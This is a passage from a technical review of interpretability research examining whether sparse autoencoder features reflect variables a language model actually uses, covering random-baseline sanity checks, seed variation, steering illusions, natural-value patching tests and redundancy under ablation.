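In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had worked on Gemma Scope, reported that SAEs had not helped with a practical safety task. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than linear probes, which take little compute and need no dictionary. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment".

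*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a wider range of uses. SAEs at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, and for classifiers that draw on several tokens, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that the apparent advantage of SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on the alternative.

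These studies test association, so they provide little direct evidence about whether features cause anything. They do remove one indirect argument for features. If a dictionary contained the variables the model uses to recognise harmful requests, a classifier built on them might be expected to work well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would depend less on accidents of the training data. Either the dictionary lacks good features for harmful intent, or they help less than people had hoped. Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

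### Dictionaries with random parts

A direct test of whether training discovers features is to prevent most of the discovery and see what changes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at or kept near their random starting values. One version fixed the decoder directions and trained only the encoder and biases. Another fixed the encoder's weights instead. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

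| Measure | Random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Only the last measure tests causes, and on it the random baselines did as well as the trained SAEs. Edits made with either one changed the model's answers, but the result makes a good editing score weaker evidence that the dictionary has found the model's variables.

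The tie may come from how this version of RAVEL selects features, since it can select thousands at once. This model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a few thousand random directions would be enough to build almost any edit. If the procedure selected that many features here, the test could hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a random one.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in this space have a cosine near zero, so this leaves plenty of room to learn. Random dictionaries also do not always match trained ones, as Makelov and colleagues found when they tested frozen decoders on the indirect-object task.

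Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE on the sums, giving each the correct dictionary width and number of active features. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

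When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK, for example, found three). When some directions were far more common than others, as seems true of real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

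So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions, even when a correct set of directions exists. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures cannot establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. This leaves open whether some features in a trained dictionary are the model's own. Tracing a particular feature from input to output provides evidence about that feature that doesn't depend on the dictionary's overall scores.

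### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A large language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature from the text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether markers in other passages correctly showed where the feature was active.

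Explanations of features from random networks often scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores for random networks were relatively low in the smallest model, but they were closer to the scores for trained networks in larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that random networks preserve enough of the structure of text for an SAE to find readable features. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to explain and can exist in an untrained network.

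The two sets of features differed, however, in a way the standard scores don't measure. Most features in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

The experiment is about labels, and a random network has no competent behaviour for a feature to explain. Given its result, a readable label can't be treated as evidence that the model learned the feature, let alone uses it. The successes in Claude and GPT-4o relied on edits as well as labels.

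### Different seeds, different features

Even on a trained model, two SAE training runs can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. When SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found similar differences in several layers of three language models. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

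Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete and universal list of what the model uses. Their result rules out treating any one dictionary as complete. Whether a correct list exists is less clear. Each run may find a different part of a much longer list of real features, or it may divide the same information in its own way. Some differences between dictionaries may come from feature splitting, where one dictionary has several narrow features in place of a broad feature in another.

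Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on artificial data show that SAEs can miss most of a list of features that does exist. But TopK SAEs, which were the best at recovering that list, are the less consistent type on Llama. Perhaps real activations, unlike the artificial ones, are not sums of a fixed set of directions.

Defenders reply that features can have real causal effects even if other descriptions are possible. Suppose an activation vector is (3, 1) and the output *m* equals its first entry. One dictionary describes the vector using the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 3 and 1. Another describes the same vector using (1, 0) and (1, 1), with activations of 2 and 1. Ablating (1, 0) lowers *m* by 3 in the first dictionary and by 2 in the second. Both numbers are correct because they measure the effects of different edits.

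I think this reply is right but incomplete. If removing 55 features makes a classifier stop relying on gender, it doesn't matter for that purpose whether another dictionary would have offered a different 55. But in the example, the measured effect of the direction (1, 0) depends on which other features are in the dictionary, even though both dictionaries contain that direction. A statement such as "the model relies mostly on this feature" is therefore partly about the dictionary. A researcher would need further evidence to say that the model itself uses the feature as a variable, such as finding that it recurs across seeds with similar effects, or that later layers respond specifically to its direction.

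### Are the model's own neurons readable?

If SAE features are only one description, neurons are an obvious alternative, since they are parts of the network itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata says that the famous examples of superposition were misread and that most neurons in modern models can be understood without an SAE.

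Some of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that early interpretability researchers studied closely. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. Under the superposition hypothesis, smaller networks should instead combine unrelated things in one neuron.

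The essay compares older and newer measurements of how interpretable neurons are in language models. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In a preliminary audit of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, and leaves the details to a companion paper.

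The essay attributes many apparently mixed neurons to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was reasonable, though the final set of inputs looks arbitrary.

Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The percentages need caution because they depend on how many weak activations the raters include and what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The language-model comparison doesn't isolate model size, because the tools, architectures and standards of judgement also changed. In the image models, the improvement came from architecture, and readability hardly depended on size.

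Heap and colleagues' results raise a further doubt about the 90% figure, because readable labels can come from the structure of text alone. Auditing a randomised Qwen with the same tools would show how much of that figure reflects what the model learned. Even a neuron with one clear function might have little influence on the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues' finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features is more relevant to the question of influence, but it conflicts with the earlier result in Pythia-70M, where circuits of neurons had to be much larger than circuits of features.

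If Cammarata is right, researchers would have less need for an SAE to interpret MLP layers. They would still need another way to describe the residual stream, because it has no neurons of its own. Many of the SAEs in the causal experiments, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, were trained on the residual stream.

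## Whether changing behaviour by steering shows that the model uses the feature

Steering is the easiest causal test to run on an SAE feature, and it produced the best-known results, such as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. Most critics accept that steering changes what a model writes, but they object that strong steering may work through pathways that are inactive when the model processes ordinary text.

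### How an edit can use an idle route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that has three hidden units. The first copies the input, but the output ignores it. The second can affect the output but is zero on every input. The third copies the input and passes it on, so it alone normally determines the output. For illustration, suppose the output is the third unit plus twice the second. On an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. An experimenter then takes the direction that mixes the first two units equally and replaces its value with the one from a run on an input of 5. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5, the same output that copying the third unit would have given.

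The direction tracks the input because of the first unit and changes the output because of the second, but the network never uses it to compute the output from the input. The paper proposes checking for this by removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second unit, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

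The copied value came from a real input, so keeping to natural values does not rule out this illusion. Che and Li note that the construction concerns the hidden activations of MLP layers, and that the researchers who devised it think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. Researchers also disagree about how often it happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) mentions one case that the original researchers attributed to a dormant pathway and that others interpret differently.

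Observing a model on ordinary text is not enough to determine how it will respond to an edit. Two models could give the same output for every activation that ordinary text produces and still respond differently to an edit in a direction along which those activations never vary. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. In the four pairs of models and SAEs they tested, the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside the span of the observed activations. This result is less concerning because they compared each edit with groups of at most 11 prompts, which span at most 10 dimensions. They also found that the model's own gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had any effect.

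*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that almost surely no prompt can produce a steered model's activations. The possible prompts are countable, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous space, and a steered activation will almost surely miss them all. This holds however small the edit is, though, so a steered activation could be negligibly far from one that a prompt produces. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that users could get the steered behaviour by prompting, but it doesn't distinguish edits that resemble the model's normal operation from edits that don't. To do that, researchers have to measure how far the edit moves the activations.

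### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's tests of sufficiency and use set a feature only to values that the model produces on real inputs. The behaviour, such as declining to answer, is more likely on the target input, *c*₁ (a question about an unfamiliar film), than on the matched comparison input, *c*₀ (a similar question about a familiar film). The feature's natural values on the two inputs are *Z*₁ and *Z*₀, and *Y*(*c*, *z*) is the behaviour on input *c* when the experimenter sets the feature to *z*. The natural contrast is the average difference in behaviour between the unedited runs:

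$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]$$

*Installation* copies the target's value into the comparison input, and *removal* copies the comparison's value into the target input. Che and Li express both effects as fractions of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}} \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

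In both tests, a fraction of 1 means that the copied value moves the behaviour, on average, all the way to its level on the other input, and 0 means that it changes nothing. The fraction can be below 0 if the edit moves the behaviour in the opposite direction, or above 1 if it moves the behaviour past that level.

*Downstream rescue* restores the feature's natural value while an edit earlier in the model, which changed both the feature and the behaviour, is still in place. If *Y*ᵤ is the behaviour under the upstream edit and *Y*ᵤ₊ᵣ the behaviour after restoration, the fraction of the damage that restoration repairs is

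$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{U+R} - Y_U\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U\big]}$$

Suppose a model declines 60% of questions about unfamiliar films, an upstream edit lowers this to 40%, and restoring the feature brings it back to 55%. Restoring the feature recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points lost, so the rescue fraction is 0.75. A fraction of 1 means restoring the feature reverses the edit's whole effect, and 0 means the edit changed the behaviour entirely through routes other than the feature.

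### The unknown-entity feature

The feature that Che and Li examined most closely comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who asked Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features active on one group but not the other in all four categories. The best unknown-entity feature was also active on misspelled names and invented song titles.

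Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model with this feature, and it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. As a baseline, they also steered it with ten random features. They gave some evidence that the model uses the feature, too. When they altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the feature's direction, the model declined to answer far fewer questions.

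Che and Li repeated the steering at the lower end of the published range and then tried smaller changes. In the table, "abstention" means any response that declines, expresses uncertainty or rejects the question instead of answering it. The first row comes from one sample of 400 questions about unknown entities, and the other two rows come from another sample of 400.

| Edit | Tokens edited | Abstention before and after | Change in points (95% interval) |
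|---|---|---|---|
| Published steering | Last token of the name to the end of the prompt | 33.0% → 79.0% | +46.0 (40.5 to 51.5) |
| Feature set to a high natural value (15.5) | Last token of the name | 37.0% → 38.5% | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| Feature set to the value that steering reaches (117.8) | Last token of the name | 37.0% → 49.0% | +12.0 |

The natural value was near the 95th percentile of the feature's unedited activations, which had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. At this one token, only a value several times higher than any the model produced by itself clearly changed the behaviour. The two edits differed by 10.5 points (6.4 to 14.6).

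The table also shows that steering strength only partly explains the published effect. Even at the published strength, editing one token had about a quarter of the effect of editing all of them. The experiment does not show what would happen if the feature were set to a natural value at every one of those tokens.

For the paired tests, Che and Li matched 148 questions about unknown entities with questions of the same type about known ones. The model declined to answer 58.1% of the unknown-entity questions and 30.4% of the known-entity ones, a difference of 27.7 points (20.3 to 35.1). Installing the unknown-entity feature's value reproduced 12% of this difference (−10% to 34%), and removing it eliminated 7% (−12% to 29%). Both intervals include zero but also allow for a contribution of around a third, so the result rules out the feature as the main contributor at this token but not as a minor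 one. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on this feature, so it may contribute more than the removal test showed.

A second experiment shows that the activations did contain the missing information. It used a companion feature that responds to known entities, and questions that refer to the same thing by a common name or a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8). When the researchers copied the entire residual stream vector from the common name's last token into the run with the rare name, accuracy rose by 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). When they copied only the feature's value, accuracy changed by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). The vector at that token therefore carried nearly all of the advantage, but they detected no contribution from this feature.

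### A positive case and two lopsided ones

These tests would be of little use if no representation could pass them, so Che and Li applied them to 147 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled in their study of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The features come from the residual stream after each of the model's six layers. The original test sentences reused nouns from the labelling stage, so Che and Li wrote 232 new pairs with nouns that had not been used in labelling.

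They also tested a direction that doesn't come from an SAE, the difference-of-means vector between unknown and known entities, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. This direction might still represent the concept if the SAE had failed to isolate it.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
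| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |

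The agreement features score close to the maximum on all three tests. Editing random sets of features, matched for number and frequency, changed the difference between the two verbs' logits by only 0.28 to 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. This is the best evidence so far that SAE features can cause a behaviour at their natural values. But the result comes from editing a large group of features after every layer of a very small model, whereas the entity tests changed one feature at one layer. A single agreement feature might also have very little effect by itself.

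The Llama and Gemma directions fail in opposite ways. If a direction's effect added to the effects of everything else in the prompt, installing and removing it would give the same fraction, so a gap between the two means the effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. If either of two signals is enough to make the model decline, installing one produces the whole behaviour but removing one changes nothing. If the model declines only when both are present, installing one changes nothing but removing one eliminates the behaviour.

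Gemma's results, including the weak rescue, fit a model that needs both signals. Llama's are closer to what we would expect if either signal were enough, since installation raised abstention from 30% to 70% while removal lowered it only from 75% to 72%. But if either were enough, restoring one after an upstream edit should have brought back most of the behaviour. It brought back only about a quarter, so Llama's arrangement must be more complicated than two interchangeable signals.

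### Reading a value and writing it

An SAE reads a feature with its encoder and writes it with its decoder, and the two generally use different directions. *Steering LLMs?* argues that this is to be expected because the encoder's weights also have to cancel out irrelevant variation, so they need not point in the direction that represents the property being detected. The paper therefore treats the decoder direction as the feature's representation.

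Setting a feature to its natural value can therefore mean more than one edit. For the unknown-entity feature, adding one unit of its decoder direction raises the activation computed by the encoder by only about 0.28. That activation averaged 4.6 higher on unknown entities than on known ones, so Che and Li had to add about 16 units to reproduce the difference. Their edit was about 3.5 times as large as the difference in activation, which makes it less likely that the result was weak because the edit was too small.

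For the agreement features, Che and Li compared two ways of setting the activations to the same values. The usual method, the decoder update, changes the residual stream vector by adding each feature's decoder direction multiplied by the change in that feature's activation. Because the directions overlap, the encoder's output for the edited vector differs somewhat from the requested values. The other method searches for a change to the vector that makes the encoder output almost exactly those values.

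The more exact method reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal was almost the same at 0.98. This is probably because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's readings, and the search can produce the desired readings with a change to the residual stream unlike the one a different sentence would have produced.

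Both methods made the model prefer the intended verb on about 99% of pairs, but they differed in how strongly the model preferred it. The average error in the logit difference was 0.6 with the decoder update and 1.5 with the other method. A researcher who recorded only which verb the model preferred would have missed this difference.

### What counts as an equally strong edit

Comparing edits of equal strength may not avoid these problems, because the result depends on how the researcher defines strength, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They kept the dictionary and a group of 6 or 12 features fixed and changed only the method that assigns activations to the features. One method was the SAE's own encoder. Another used only the features that the encoder had already turned on, and recalculated their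 activations to fit the original vector at least as well as the encoder did.

They then patched the features between paired sentences that call for "is" or "are", or for "himself" or "herself", in Gemma and Llama models. Before comparing the two methods, they rescaled the second method's edit, mainly to match either the length of the encoder's edit or its overall effect on the model's next-token probabilities. They measured that effect by the KL divergence between the probabilities before and after the edit.

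On 304 new test cases in Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's edit made the model switch to the other sentence's verb 175 times. When the two edits were matched by length, the alternative edit failed to produce 11 of those switches and produced one that the encoder's edit had not. When they were matched by effect on the output, they had the same outcome in every case. The average difference between their effects on the verbs' logits was 0.181 when matched by length and 0.021 when matched by effect on the output.

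Zhang and colleagues also constructed activations whose edits had the same length as the encoder's at every token but a different direction. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the effects differed by an average of 0.75 logits in the cases where they could later match the outputs. Two edits to the same features can therefore have clearly different effects even when their lengths are equal and their reconstructions are equally good, so equal length is weak evidence that two edits are comparable.

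Matching by output also has limits. It uses the model's output on the case being tested, including the two answers, so some of the agreement is built in. On 24 sentences about gender, matching the length separately at each token gave closer agreement than matching the output did. When the researchers left the two answer words out of the output comparison, matching by output still reduced the differences for verbs but increased them for gender.

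A stronger effect isn't better evidence either. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied directions trained to change a model's answer, and found that copying one such direction between runs often moves the output further than copying the whole vector that contains it. Suppose one part of the vector pushes the answer by +3 and the rest pushes it by −2. Copying the whole vector moves the answer by 1, while copying only the first part moves it by 3. Training that rewards larger effects will tend to select the first part, even though changing the input itself moves the answer by only 1.

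In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to change the sentiment of a film review moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole vector did. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess in their experiments by training the direction to match the model's natural response instead. They did not study SAE features, but the same bias could arise when researchers search a dictionary for the feature that steers most strongly. Copying the whole vector, as Che and Li did with the two names for a video game, gives a baseline for judging an effect.

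### Reasoning features or the word "wait"

A steered feature can also affect behaviour through the text the model writes. Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by comparing worked solutions with other text, and steering with such features has made models reason for longer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang et al., 2026) suggests a simpler explanation. Worked solutions often contain the word "wait". A feature that detects this word will separate the two kinds of text, and steering with it will make the model write "wait" more often. The model may then go back over its work, as it would after any "wait", so the feature can cause more reasoning even though it represents only a word.

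Their theory of why SAEs would find such features turns on the penalty for active features. Suppose a cue like "wait" adds a vector of length 1 in one direction, and the reasoning itself adds another of length 1 that is spread evenly over 100 directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. Each of the 100 components is only 0.1 long. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every activation and sets anything below that to zero, the SAE keeps 0.8 of the cue and loses the reasoning entirely. (These numbers are invented, and the theory covers an idealised SAE whose dictionary already contains the right directions.)

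Ma and colleagues tested whether a few words could activate features associated with reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active, including those with only small increases. In the 14 combinations reported in detail in the main text, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large increase.

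Another 248 features had not responded to the inserted words. A different language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detects and tried to prove that the feature did not detect reasoning. It wrote texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrased worked solutions until the feature stopped activating. None of the 248 passed this test for detecting reasoning. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a mathematics problem.

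This is strong evidence against labelling a feature "reasoning" just because it is active during reasoning. The zero result is less informative than it looks, because the standard was very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples of each kind, so even a useful but imperfect detector of reasoning might fail. Ma and colleagues accept that some features could respond to both wording and reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread over many features.

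The steering experiment adds little. It raised three features in Gemma 3 12B to twice their maximum activation, and none improved accuracy on competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions. One lowered the science score from 37.9% to 13.6%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and it looks more like general disruption than a change in reasoning.

### The defence of steering

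Defenders of steering can accept all of this and reply that steering was never meant to show which features the model uses. Someone who wants a model to decline more questions about unfamiliar people needs an edit that works reliably and has tolerable side effects, whether or not the model would have used the same mechanism by itself. Che and Li's own replication supports the claim that steering can control behaviour, with an increase of at least 42 points in each of the four categories.

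The objection that critics will find harder to answer is that their tests, which set one feature at one token, can miss a mechanism that spreads over many tokens and layers, as Che and Li's results show. They found a direction for refusal by comparing prompts that tell the model to answer with prompts that tell it to refuse. Setting the direction to its natural value at one token raised refusals by 29 points (18 to 39). Removing it there lowered them by only 6 (2 to 11), but ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 (35 to 55). Someone who ran only the single-token removal would have concluded that the model hardly used the direction.

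The same could be true of the unknown-entity feature. When Ferrando and colleagues blocked its direction throughout the model, refusals fell sharply, which is hard to explain if the direction plays no part in the unsteered behaviour. Their edit also blocks whatever else the model writes along that direction, including parts of other features that overlap with it, so the result is better evidence about the direction than about the feature. The two findings are compatible, because the model may use this direction in many places while the feature's value at the end of a name accounts for only a small share of the effect.

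This defence gives reasons not to conclude that the model doesn't use the feature, but it provides no evidence that the model does. We would expect a large response to steering if the feature is part of a distributed mechanism, but also if steering activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To distinguish these explanations here, researchers could set a whole group of related features to their natural values, at every token where they are normally active, and measure how much of the 27.7-point contrast this reproduces.

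## Whether a small ablation effect counts against a feature

Ablating a single SAE feature often changes a model's behaviour very little. This may be because the model doesn't use the feature, or because something else in the model does the same job. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such redundancy is very common in neural networks, since engineers can remove many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to copy it, without much loss of performance. It concludes that tests that change one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes.

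Theories of causation like Lewis's have long had this difficulty. If two causes are each enough for an effect, the effect would still have occurred with only one of them, so neither seems to have caused it.

### Two features that carry the same signal

Suppose features A and B each have an activation of 1 when a sentence has a plural subject, and the model's preference for a plural verb is

$$m = 4\,\min(1,\; a + b)$$

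Ablating A alone leaves *b* = 1, so *m* stays at 4. Ablating B alone doesn't change *m* either. Ablating both lowers *m* to 0, and restoring either one to its natural value then returns *m* to 4. Neither feature appears to matter when ablated alone, even though each is enough to produce the whole behaviour.

The table compares this arrangement with four others. In all of them, *m* is 4 before any edit and 0 when both features are removed.

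| Arrangement | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B | Gain from restoring only A | Gain from restoring only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Each adds half | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B is a backup that switches on only without A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B does nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Removing B has no effect in three of the five rows, for a different reason in each. Restoring features one at a time distinguishes the first row from the other two, but it shows no effect for either feature when the model needs both together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* compares arrangements like those in the first and third rows to OR and AND gates.

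In the backup row, the result depends on which value the experimenter gives B. B is normally off, so restoring its natural value means setting it to zero, and the behaviour does not come back. Turning B on instead would bring back the full behaviour, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that B normally helps produce it.

Removing both A and B would reveal the redundancy, but researchers don't know in advance which features to remove together. If 100 features are active at a token, they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

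### Copies in the dictionary, at other tokens and in the error

Some redundancy comes from the SAE, which may divide one signal in the model among several features. Suppose two features have the same decoder direction and activations of 3 and 2. Later layers receive that direction with a total strength of 5. Ablating the first feature leaves a strength of 2. If the later layers respond fully to anything above 1, the output won't change, even though the model depends completely on this one signal. If the SAE had a single feature for the signal, ablating it would have a large effect.

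Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for near-identical decoder directions in hundreds of SAEs. They found more of them among "dominant" features, which make up the largest share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supply 7.8% of the total. Single ablations may therefore be least reliable for the features a researcher would look at first, although a large share of activation does not guarantee a large effect on the output.

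The same information can also be present at several tokens. Attention lets the last token of a prompt read a name directly from where the name first appeared, so editing a feature at one position may leave another copy available. This could explain why removing Che and Li's refusal direction everywhere had a much larger effect than removing it at one token. But copies at other positions don't always fully explain a small effect. In an image classifier studied in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing a feature only at the location where it was most active had almost no effect, and suppressing it at every location still didn't change any prediction.

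The SAE's reconstruction error may contain another copy of the feature's signal. Researchers usually add this error back after an ablation, so any part of the signal that the SAE failed to capture stays in place. For instance, Marks and colleagues' verb-agreement circuits performed much worse without the residual-stream errors.

### Compensation in later layers

Redundancy can also arise after an ablation, when later components change their output and restore part of the behaviour. This is called self-repair. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, for example, some attention heads copy the right name to the output, and when researchers ablate them, other heads partly replace them. *The Hydra Effect* found that later layers offset about 70% of the ablated component's effect, so a component that raised a logit by 1 would seem to raise it by only 0.3.

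Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally counteract the head's effect and do so less once the head is ablated.

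*The Hydra Effect* also describes two toy mechanisms in which ablating a component would leave the output unchanged. In self-repair, a later component does nothing until the earlier one is ablated, then supplies the missing value. The zero effect is misleading here because the earlier component normally contributes to the output. In erasure, the later component always cancels the earlier one, so a zero effect is correct because the earlier one never affects the output.

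Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is closer to partial erasure. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers called these the core and changed their activation by degrees. If a core neuron's value is *a*(*x*) on one statement and *a*(*x*′) on its opposite, they set it to

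$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(a(x') - a(x)\big)$$

At λ = 1 the neuron has its natural value, at 0 it has the midpoint of the two values, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. At each setting, the researchers measured how much a later component *r* contributed to the correct verdict. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should contribute nothing at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

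$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 of these with negative slopes counterweights. As the core's signal weakens, a counterweight's contribution moves towards supporting the correct verdict, at the same rate throughout the natural range. The response therefore reflects a connection that already operates before any ablation.

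A small ablation effect understates a feature's contribution when a backup reduces the effect, but not when a counterweight does. Suppose a feature raises the logit of the right answer by 3, and a counterweight lowers it by 1 whenever the feature is active. Ablating the feature removes both effects, so the logit falls by 2, which is the feature's net contribution to an ordinary run. If there were no counterweight and a backup added 1 only after the ablation, the logit would also fall by 2, but the feature would have been contributing 3.

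By the same formula, zero ablation can be a much larger edit than it seems. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, on both statements removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 on the true statement corresponds to λ = −4, which is four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's own value. On the false statement, zero corresponds to λ = +4, so the ablation strengthens the signal for "false". This problem doesn't arise for an SAE feature that is active on one statement and zero on the other, because zeroing it where it is active is the same as patching in its value from the other statement.

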